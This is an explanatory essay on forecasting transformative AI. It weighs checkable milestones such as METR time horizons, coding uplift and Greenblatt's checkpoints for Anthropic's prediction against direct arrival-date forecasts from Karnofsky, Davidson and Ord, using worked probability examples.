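# Forecasting transformative AI through milestones or by a single arrival date

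## Milestones, arrival dates and paths

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters give a date for its arrival, or spread probability over many dates. Others name milestones they expect first, such as the automation of programming, and give a date or a probability for each. The milestones should happen earlier, so readers can check these forecasts years sooner. But transformative AI is less likely to arrive through a specific series of milestones, all in order and on time, than to arrive by any path.

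### What the forecasts are about

The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written when the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, it could become able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it could become able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Third, a technology based on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could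 itself be the main driver of such a transition.

An AI could be transformative without being artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do everything a person can. It would count if it sped up a few important sciences enough, whatever it was bad at. The definition is still very demanding, and Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, partly because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution".

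A date also depends on which moment the forecaster has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Karnofsky's two definitions also differ in this way. The rough one requires the transition to happen, while AI that could do most jobs would meet the detailed one before any employer used it.

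An arrival forecast gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for transformative AI itself, whatever route leads there. In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. That forecast is still open more than ten years later, and even in 2036 a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 10% was a sensible estimate.

### Milestones and the rules for judging them

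A milestone is a checkable event that forecasters expect before transformative AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

Forecasters can combine milestones into a list or a path. In a milestone list, each milestone has its own probability and is scored separately, and the forecaster doesn't claim that all of them will happen. "Automated coding by 2028, 30%; automated AI research by 2030, 20%" is a short list. A path is a particular set of milestones in a particular order, sometimes with dates, such as "automated coding by 2028, then automated AI research by 2030, then transformative AI by 2035". The same group's scenario *AI 2027* is a long and detailed path.

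Either way, somebody has to decide whether each event took place. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision, for example "METR has published a 50% time horizon above ten hours for a public model". Without them, it can be hard to tell what a forecast predicts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) cite an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and remark that one must read that author's paper carefully to learn what would count as one.

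Writing the rules down can narrow the question, though. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. Sarma and colleagues think this is close to unavoidable, because the site has to narrow a broad idea to make it checkable. A narrower target is easier to hit, so the date is probably too early for the broad idea. In surveys, researchers also give dates decades apart for different definitions of human-level AI.

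Two measurements come up again and again in AI milestones, and both are easy to misread.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a set of tasks, had AI models try the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

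METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone, and it does not mean GPT-5 can do any two-hour job. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, so the human times are closer to what a new hire would need than someone who already knows the project. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so reliably testing a forecast of a 40-hour horizon would require longer tasks.

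Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI help than without it. If a job that used to take three days now takes one, the uplift is three. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. All of these figures are self-reported, and people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

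The gap widens at the scale of a company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis with which some METR colleagues disagree, asked how much more research that implies. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic model (the Cobb–Douglas production function) then gives

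researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa settles on about 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier or less useful. The company's overall research pace depends on computing power as well as people, and one rough adjustment for that lowers the 2.8 to about 1.8. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI fell well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. So a milestone worded "AI doubles the speed of AI research" may or may not have happened in mid-2026, depending on whether the rules count lines of code, a researcher's output or the company's progress.

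### The probability of several events together

The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Armstrong and colleagues give the example that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. A person can think this conditional claim is nearly certain and still think mass unemployment is unlikely, because such an AI may never be built.

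The chain rule connects the two kinds of probability. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

No factor on the right can be larger than 1, so adding an event either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. A joint probability therefore can't exceed the probability of any of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this holds whether or not the events influence one another.

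Most people accept that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, but they break this rule when a plausible story links the events. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman put questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the pair.

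They objected to using scenarios as the main tool for judging probability, though they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky makes the same objection to futurists. When a story about the future includes China and an arms race, he asks how anyone could know that it will be China.

### A toy example

The numbers here are invented. A forecaster gives transformative AI by the end of 2035 a 40% chance. She also sketches a path, with automated coding by the end of 2028, automated AI research by the end of 2030 and transformative AI by the end of 2035. She thinks the coding milestone has a 30% chance. If it happens on time, she gives the research milestone 50%, and if both happen on time, she gives transformative AI 80%. The whole path then has a probability of

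0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12

or 12%. The other 28 percentage points of her 40% belong to futures in which transformative AI still arrives by 2035 but gets there differently. Perhaps automated coding slips to the spring of 2029, which breaks the path as surely as if it had never come. (Multiplying the plain probabilities of the three events is a common mistake. If automated AI research by 2030 has a 20% chance overall, that gives 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 2.4%, five times too low, because it ignores how much each step helps the next.)

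Her path forecast has a lower probability, but she can check it early. Suppose she also gives transformative AI by 2035 a 40% chance if coding is automated on time but research is late. If coding has been automated by the end of 2028, her arrival forecast rises from 40% to 60%. If it hasn't, the path is ruled out, but her arrival forecast only falls to about 31%.

A forecaster could publish a list of milestones with a separate probability for each: automated coding by 2028 at 30%, automated AI research by 2030 at 20%, and transformative AI by 2035 at 40%. Adding more milestones would not lower the 40%, because the list doesn't commit her to all of them happening. The probability falls only if she combines the events into a path, a single forecast that all of them will happen. The objection that detail makes a forecast less likely therefore applies to paths, but not to separately scored milestones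 added to an arrival date.

The items can be scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If automated coding arrives by 2028, her 30% forecast scores 0.49 on that item.

A list of separate probabilities does not show how the milestones are related. If a forecaster gives two milestones probabilities of 30% and 20%, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 20%. Unless she also publishes conditional probabilities, a reader cannot tell how much a milestone reached in 2028 should change her arrival forecast. The list does provide evidence about her reliability, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend using what they call partial predictions on the road to AI to test an expert's general success.

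### Three views and four questions

Those who favour milestones want forecasts that can be checked against events and corrected in time to be useful. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and they propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Those who prefer to forecast arrival directly reply that transformative AI may come by a route nobody has written down. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate relied on there being many possible paths, and an arrival forecast covers them all. Some sceptics of early arrival apply the chain rule to arrival itself. They argue that if transformative AI requires many uncertain steps whatever the route, the product of their probabilities is small and an early date is unlikely.

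The disagreement is about four questions. How much does it matter that there are many possible paths, each improbable on its own? When a milestone's forecast date arrives, can anyone judge whether it has happened? How accurate have milestone forecasts been so far? And which milestones are necessary (they must come before transformative AI on every path) or sufficient (transformative AI follows with high probability within a stated time)?

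## The case for forecasting through milestones

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, often decades ahead and with no intermediate predictions to check. The case for milestones starts with the fact that those forecasts look poor, and with a psychological explanation of why the forecasters were unlikely to improve.

### A database of arrival dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI collected for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Ninety-five gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Transformative AI is a different target, but predicting a date for either is difficult in much the same way.

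The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If an author gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. Some authors had predicted AI slightly below human level or well above it, and he used their dates unchanged. "Within thirty years" becomes 15 years if read as a range and 30 if read as a deadline, so the results partly depend on his judgement.

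But the disagreement is too large for that to explain. Gaps of fifty years between predictions are common. In their 2014 follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out every date beyond 2100. Still, more than a third of the predicted dates lie 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed follow the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a research group's edited version of the collection, predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, so the expected date moved later as the years passed.

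One popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong mid-career. The data don't fit another explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

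They also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and the finding was widely repeated. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 others, and the follow-up gave the two groups spreads of 26 and 27 years. In 2016 Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that they had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. The 62 predictions were those that rested on "expert authority", whoever had made them, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The follow-up's spreads come from the same database and presumably contain the same error.

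AI Impacts sorted the predictors by field, and Armstrong then calculated how far ahead each group's predicted dates were. Among AI researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, but these percentages don't measure which group was more accurate.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. They disagree widely, many of their predictions have already failed, and research on expertise suggests they should find the task very hard. This evidence doesn't depend on how the predictors are sorted, so the correction doesn't undermine the broader conclusion.

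### Feedback and smaller questions

Armstrong and Sotala based their diagnosis on a table by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists ten properties of tasks that experts do well or badly. Experts do well at tasks that come up repeatedly, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. Without feedback, their performance drops sharply. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but human-level AI arrives only once, and most people who predict it will get no feedback before then. Only one of the ten properties, that everyone expects some errors, clearly favours people who predict AI.

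A forecaster can split the problem into smaller ones, practise on related questions that resolve sooner, and publish interim predictions to test her assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala expected people who did so to forecast better, and were surprised by how many didn't. They also point out that when experts judge badly, a simple model built from the experts' own criteria often does better. They praise the forecast that people will create AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it, because it comes with testable predictions along the way.

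Milestones put this advice into practice. By the chain rule, each milestone added to a path lowers the path's probability, because every step has to happen. This is compatible with Armstrong and Sotala's remark that spelling out a prediction's assumptions makes it constrain the future less and makes it more likely to be true, since the prediction then covers only the cases where those assumptions hold.

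In the previous section's toy example, the forecaster gave automated coding by 2028 a 30% chance, and transformative AI by 2035 a 60% chance if that happened. The chance of both is therefore 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Her conditional forecast, that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 *if* coding is automated by 2028, fails only if coding is automated on time and transformative AI doesn't follow by 2035. The chance of that is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. But there is a 70% chance that coding will be late, and then nobody can test the conditional forecast. So a forecaster who wants to be checked has to say how likely each condition is as well as adding conditions.

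### How much one early check can tell

Suppose a forecaster thinks that she lives in one of two worlds, and that they are equally likely. In the fast world AI progresses quickly, and each milestone on her list has a 95% chance of arriving on time. In the slow world each has a 35% chance. Within either world, one milestone's success doesn't affect the next. (All the numbers are invented.)

Before she has checked anything, the first milestone has a chance of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 65%. If it arrives on time, Bayes' rule gives

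P(fast given a hit) = (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.65 ≈ 0.73

and the next milestone becomes more likely too:

P(next milestone given a hit) ≈ 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.35 ≈ 0.79

If the first milestone doesn't arrive on time,

P(fast given a miss) = (0.5 × 0.05) / 0.35 ≈ 0.07

and the next milestone's chance falls to about 39%. Suppose she also thinks that transformative AI by 2035 has an 80% chance in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. Then a single check in, say, 2027 moves her arrival forecast a long way:

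| | Fast world | Next milestone on time | Transformative AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| After a hit | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| After a miss | 7% | 39% | 24% |

A miss would change her forecast more than a hit would. A hit is only 2.7 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, while a miss is 13 times as likely in the slow world as in the fast one. She would need three hits in a row to become 95% confident that she is in the fast world, but one miss would nearly rule the fast world out.

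These large updates depend on choosing a milestone that is much more likely in one world than in the other. The useful milestones are therefore ones that people who expect different arrival dates disagree about. If a milestone had a 95% chance in the fast world and a 90% chance in the slow one, reaching it would raise the probability of the fast world only from 50% to 51%. A forecaster can score well on near-certain milestones like this and learn almost nothing about when transformative AI will arrive.

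### Checkpoints for Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, by which it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That November, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to make the prediction testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

To judge Anthropic's prediction, Greenblatt first had to decide what would count as powerful AI. He took it to mean AI that can do AI research and development with almost no human help, and can also do most of the scientific and office work that people do remotely. If AIs obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. He thought automated AI research would be the easiest part to judge, at least for people inside the companies. The probability was also unclear, because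 Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another. Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%.

A single miss in 2027 would be only weak evidence against a 50% forecast, and it would come late. Greenblatt wanted earlier events that Anthropic expected and he didn't. In the two-world model, those are the informative events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted how much code AI would write, but Greenblatt considered this a poor measure because AI can write most of the code and still speed up the work only modestly.

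Greenblatt worked out checkpoints himself, starting from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. He set Anthropic's date for powerful AI at March 2027, only 17 months after October 2025, so he shortened the remaining steps to about 60% of their length (17/27 ≈ 0.63) and adjusted some of them by judgement.

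| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AIs can do at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | Complete about half of engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Complete most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3× | Complete most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5× | Complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Do virtually all research engineering |
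| February 2027 | | Do virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look like the table's March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast as without AI. In a reply to a reader of the LessWrong version of the post, he said that the checkpoints would require time horizons to double in less than a month, when he expected about five and a half. He also doubted that faster engineering would speed up everything else. Even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, he estimated, overall AI progress might only become 70% faster. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. (He thought that most of his objections also applied to OpenAI's dated research goals.)

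He also wrote down in advance how he would react. If June 2026 matched the table, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.8, almost exactly the effect of a hit in the two-world model. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit its prediction had failed.

A forecaster can reasonably expect to change a forecast later without changing it now, because a likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other. For the two-world forecaster, a 65% chance of raising the probability of the fast world by 23 percentage points balances a 35% chance of lowering it by 43.

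### How the checkpoints compare with 2026

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected, but on most measures it was slower than the checkpoints. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that research engineering was sped up about 1.4 times at the start of the year. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding, and Kwa estimated a speed-up of about 2.5 times for researchers at Anthropic in the second quarter. Both are above the 1.75 Greenblatt had expected by December and below the "almost 3" in the table for June. Responses to an internal Anthropic survey in April averaged four times, which would put the company ahead of schedule, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. These figures measure somewhat different things, so the comparison is rough.

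The evidence on tasks was more surprising. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AIs could often complete software projects that would take people months or even years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. An AI can write tests for such a project and keep correcting its work until it passes. In a timeline for Anthropic, Greenblatt had forecast that AIs would complete very large, easily checked projects in October or November 2026, so they were doing something similar about half a year early.

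But he thought that time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only a half to a third as long as on METR's test tasks. The best model measured by January had reached about five hours on METR's tasks, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That suggests roughly two hours on company tasks, while the table required a full day by March. Newer models soon did much better on METR's tasks, though the measurements were unreliable.

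In response, Greenblatt roughly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He could also identify his mistake, which was to expect time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, when they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

The AI Futures Project revised its dates at around the same time. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he concluded from new measurements that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. If he had published only an arrival date, readers would have had a harder time seeing which expectation had been wrong or judging whether the revision was the right size.

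Anthropic's prediction itself remains open until July 2027.

### Surveys and policy triggers

Before Greenblatt derived checkpoints for one company's prediction, survey researchers had tried to collect them from many experts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed all the questions. They defined transformative AI as AI that significantly changes society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. They didn't use the term in the survey, but asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, either with many specialised systems together or with one broadly capable system.

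| Share of paid tasks | Type of AI | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many specialised systems | 10 years (2028) |
| 90% | Many specialised systems | 25 years (2043) |
| 90% | One broad system | 32.5 years (about 2051) |
| 99% | Many specialised systems | 50 years (2068) |
| 99% | One broad system | 50 years (2068) |

With five levels, the first forecast can be checked forty years before the last. The survey also included four questions about the next three years to test how well the respondents could forecast. Two were about self-driving cars, and one asked some respondents whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

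The short-term questions were much easier to settle than the levels. Respondents thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% by 2023. Scoring the 2023 forecast would require listing every kind of paid task and trying AI on each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a current expert panel forecasts both the arrival of AGI and near-term progress in METR's time horizons. The time-horizon forecasts are more practical to score because METR regularly publishes the numbers.

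Governments can also use milestones to decide when to reopen a policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing observable triggers in advance. If AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research, officials who had planned for a distant arrival should revise their assumptions. Security measures would depend on what AI can demonstrably do, even before any company sells it, while help for workers would depend on job losses and wages. Officials could do this without agreeing on an arrival year, which is perhaps the strongest practical argument for milestones.

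Sarma and colleagues don't want a trigger to set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single event changed policy dramatically. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. In Greenblatt's experiments, AIs did months of work on easily checked software, which on one reading already meets the first trigger, but they made poor decisions when the task was less clearly specified. The second trigger is hard for outsiders to observe because the AI companies hold the best data on how much of their research AI does.

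### Does practice on near events help with distant ones?

Sarma and colleagues also raise a problem for the whole approach. A forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a certain test by next year, but badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. Experience predicting how quickly AI masters new tests may not teach a forecaster anything about how quickly society reorganises around a technology.

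An early check can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. The forecaster in the two-world model learns which world she is probably in without getting better at forecasting. But her conclusion depends on the 95% and 35% chances she gave the milestone in the two worlds, which are themselves judgements. If the milestone really had an 80% chance in the slow world, a hit should have moved her from 50% to only 54%, and she would be badly overconfident at 73%.

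The problem is worst where progress needs new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", which depends on an idea nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well and insight very badly. A steady run of coding milestones is good evidence about grind, but if transformative AI also requires an insight, the run is little evidence of when somebody will have it. Greenblatt noticed something similar in 2026. AI research needs a lot of judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and AIs' judgement about this was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks on their own.

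Forecasters can test some of these connections, though. Greenblatt's factor of four was a guess about how far success on one kind of task carries over to another, and within months he learned that it was about five times too low. Each time a milestone is reached, forecasters can correct another such guess, and they have less left to forecast by judgement alone. The last step, from automated AI research to a transformed society, will probably stay untested until shortly before it happens. Someone who forecasts only the arrival date has to make the same judgement about that step, and has usually tested fewer of the steps before it.

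## The case for forecasting the arrival date directly

In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Large language models did not exist then, so a sequence of milestones written that year would almost certainly have left them out, and would have failed for that reason alone. Karnofsky's estimate did not have to be revised when they appeared, because it covered arrival by any route.

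That is the main attraction of forecasting arrival directly. If a forecaster sorts the future into paths that don't overlap, then

P(arrival by 2035) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + … + P(all the routes nobody has imagined)

A list of paths to transformative AI leaves out the probability of arrival by an unlisted path, which may be the largest term. A forecast of the arrival date includes that probability, but the forecaster still has to estimate it without knowing what the unlisted paths are. One way is to ignore paths altogether and base the forecast on how long people have been trying to build transformative AI.

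### Counting the years without success

Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked how likely someone should think AGI is by 2036 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

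He treated each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The forecaster first chooses a probability of success on the very first trial, 1/N. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

Each year without success slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 will have halved it after 100 such years, while someone who starts at 1/300 will take 300, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from one more year without success.

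Davidson's central choice was 1/300. He counted 64 failures by 2020, which made the chance for the next year 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years would all fail was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.96

which leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036.

The result depends mostly on N. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for someone who knows nothing about a process, amounts to setting N at 2. This gives 20% by 2036, but it also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Davidson rejected it because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He instead compared AGI with other achievements, including technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He considered all these comparisons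 weak, but they led him to a first-year chance of between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives 1% to 9% by 2036. He called the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting probability that uses some general knowledge about hard research and none about how AI works.

Davidson also counted trials by growth in researchers' total working time and in computing power, instead of by year. Both were growing quickly, so more trials would occur before 2036, and his central estimate rose to 8% with researchers and 15% with computing power. After weighting the different versions and assigning an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

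He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These made early success much less likely, but after a few decades they gave a chance of success on the next trial within a factor of two of the simple rule's. The models contain no assumption about how many steps remain, and there might be only one. So a sceptic who argues that AGI is unlikely soon because it requires many steps also has to argue that many of those steps are still ahead.

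Repeating the simple calculation today shows the method's weakness. If 2026 ends without AGI, that adds six failures to Davidson's count, and with N at 300 the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 drops to under 3%. The estimate falls even though the same six years produced ChatGPT and its successors. Davidson acknowledged that the framework leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer, which some people consider the most important evidence. He intended the result as a starting point for further updates. But to update it, a forecaster has to judge how much distance is left after recent progress, which requires something like milestones.

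### A wide spread of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines, with their probability spread over decades, rather than short or long ones. He forecast when AI would be able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

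Ord's main reason for favoring a wide range of dates is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are wrong, though many of them know things that person doesn't. The experts' own forecasts are also wider than their reputations suggest. Ord's example is Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon. In the forecast Ord used, which Kokotajlo has since revised, the most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had told a government official "four years", the official would have taken that to mean three to five.

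A wide spread doesn't protect against a mistake that all the experts share. Ord points out that "long timelines" used to mean more than thirty years and now often mean ten or twenty, so someone who averaged the experts' views before ChatGPT would since have had to shift the whole distribution toward earlier dates. Still, averaging several views is probably safer than picking one.

Ord cares about the spread mainly because it affects planning. He divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% later still. A plan that works only in the most likely term would fail almost two times in three. Ord also warns officials against the temptation to pick whichever date in the credible range suits them, or to wait until the uncertainty clears up, when it will probably be too late to do much.

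He wants some people to prepare for early arrival, because the world is least ready for it, and others to take on projects that need years to produce results. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead and the balance of power between the United States and China may have changed, which would make plans built around today's leaders less useful.

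Other people draw different conclusions from similar uncertainty. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrated on safety measures that a company could quickly add to its existing methods when needed. One of Ord's readers, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. The reader expected early arrival to be riskier and easier to plan for, and thought that work aimed at it would usually still be useful if AI came late, more so than the reverse. Two people could share Ord's distribution exactly and still divide their effort differently, so this isn't really a disagreement about dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets a minimum standard that both could accept.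 In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he writes that a plan is bad if it needs the decisive events to come after 2027, or if it needs them to happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

### Whether examples make the target clearer

Ord admits that terms such as AGI are vague, and compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud by bringing ropes, even though once inside they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it.

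To make his target less vague, he gave three examples of what would count: AI that could take over if misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader replied that this made the problem worse, because the three events are quite different and each is vague. Nobody knows how to test whether AI *could* take over, for instance, or how to tell permanently unemployable people from unemployed ones. The reader expected people to argue about these thresholds for years, as they have about AGI.

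Ord agreed that the examples were vague and might happen at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to know how long people have to solve the problem of controlling AI, or to pause its development. If he instead forecast something easier to check, such as when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. The answer would also depend on irrelevant details. Perhaps 1% of remote jobs will always go to people because the law requires a responsible human.

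Who is right depends on how far apart the three events would be. If they all came within a year or two, the examples would narrow the target enough that it wouldn't matter much which one a reader had in mind. If AI could take over in 2030 but half of all people became unemployable only in 2060, "transformative AI by 2040" would be true on one reading and false on another. Ord can tolerate some of this ambiguity because his interval is almost a century wide, but someone who predicts a particular year can't.

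### Forecasts from autumn 2026

Many recent forecasts name a particular year or a narrow range of years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years; earlier in the year he had said three to five. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

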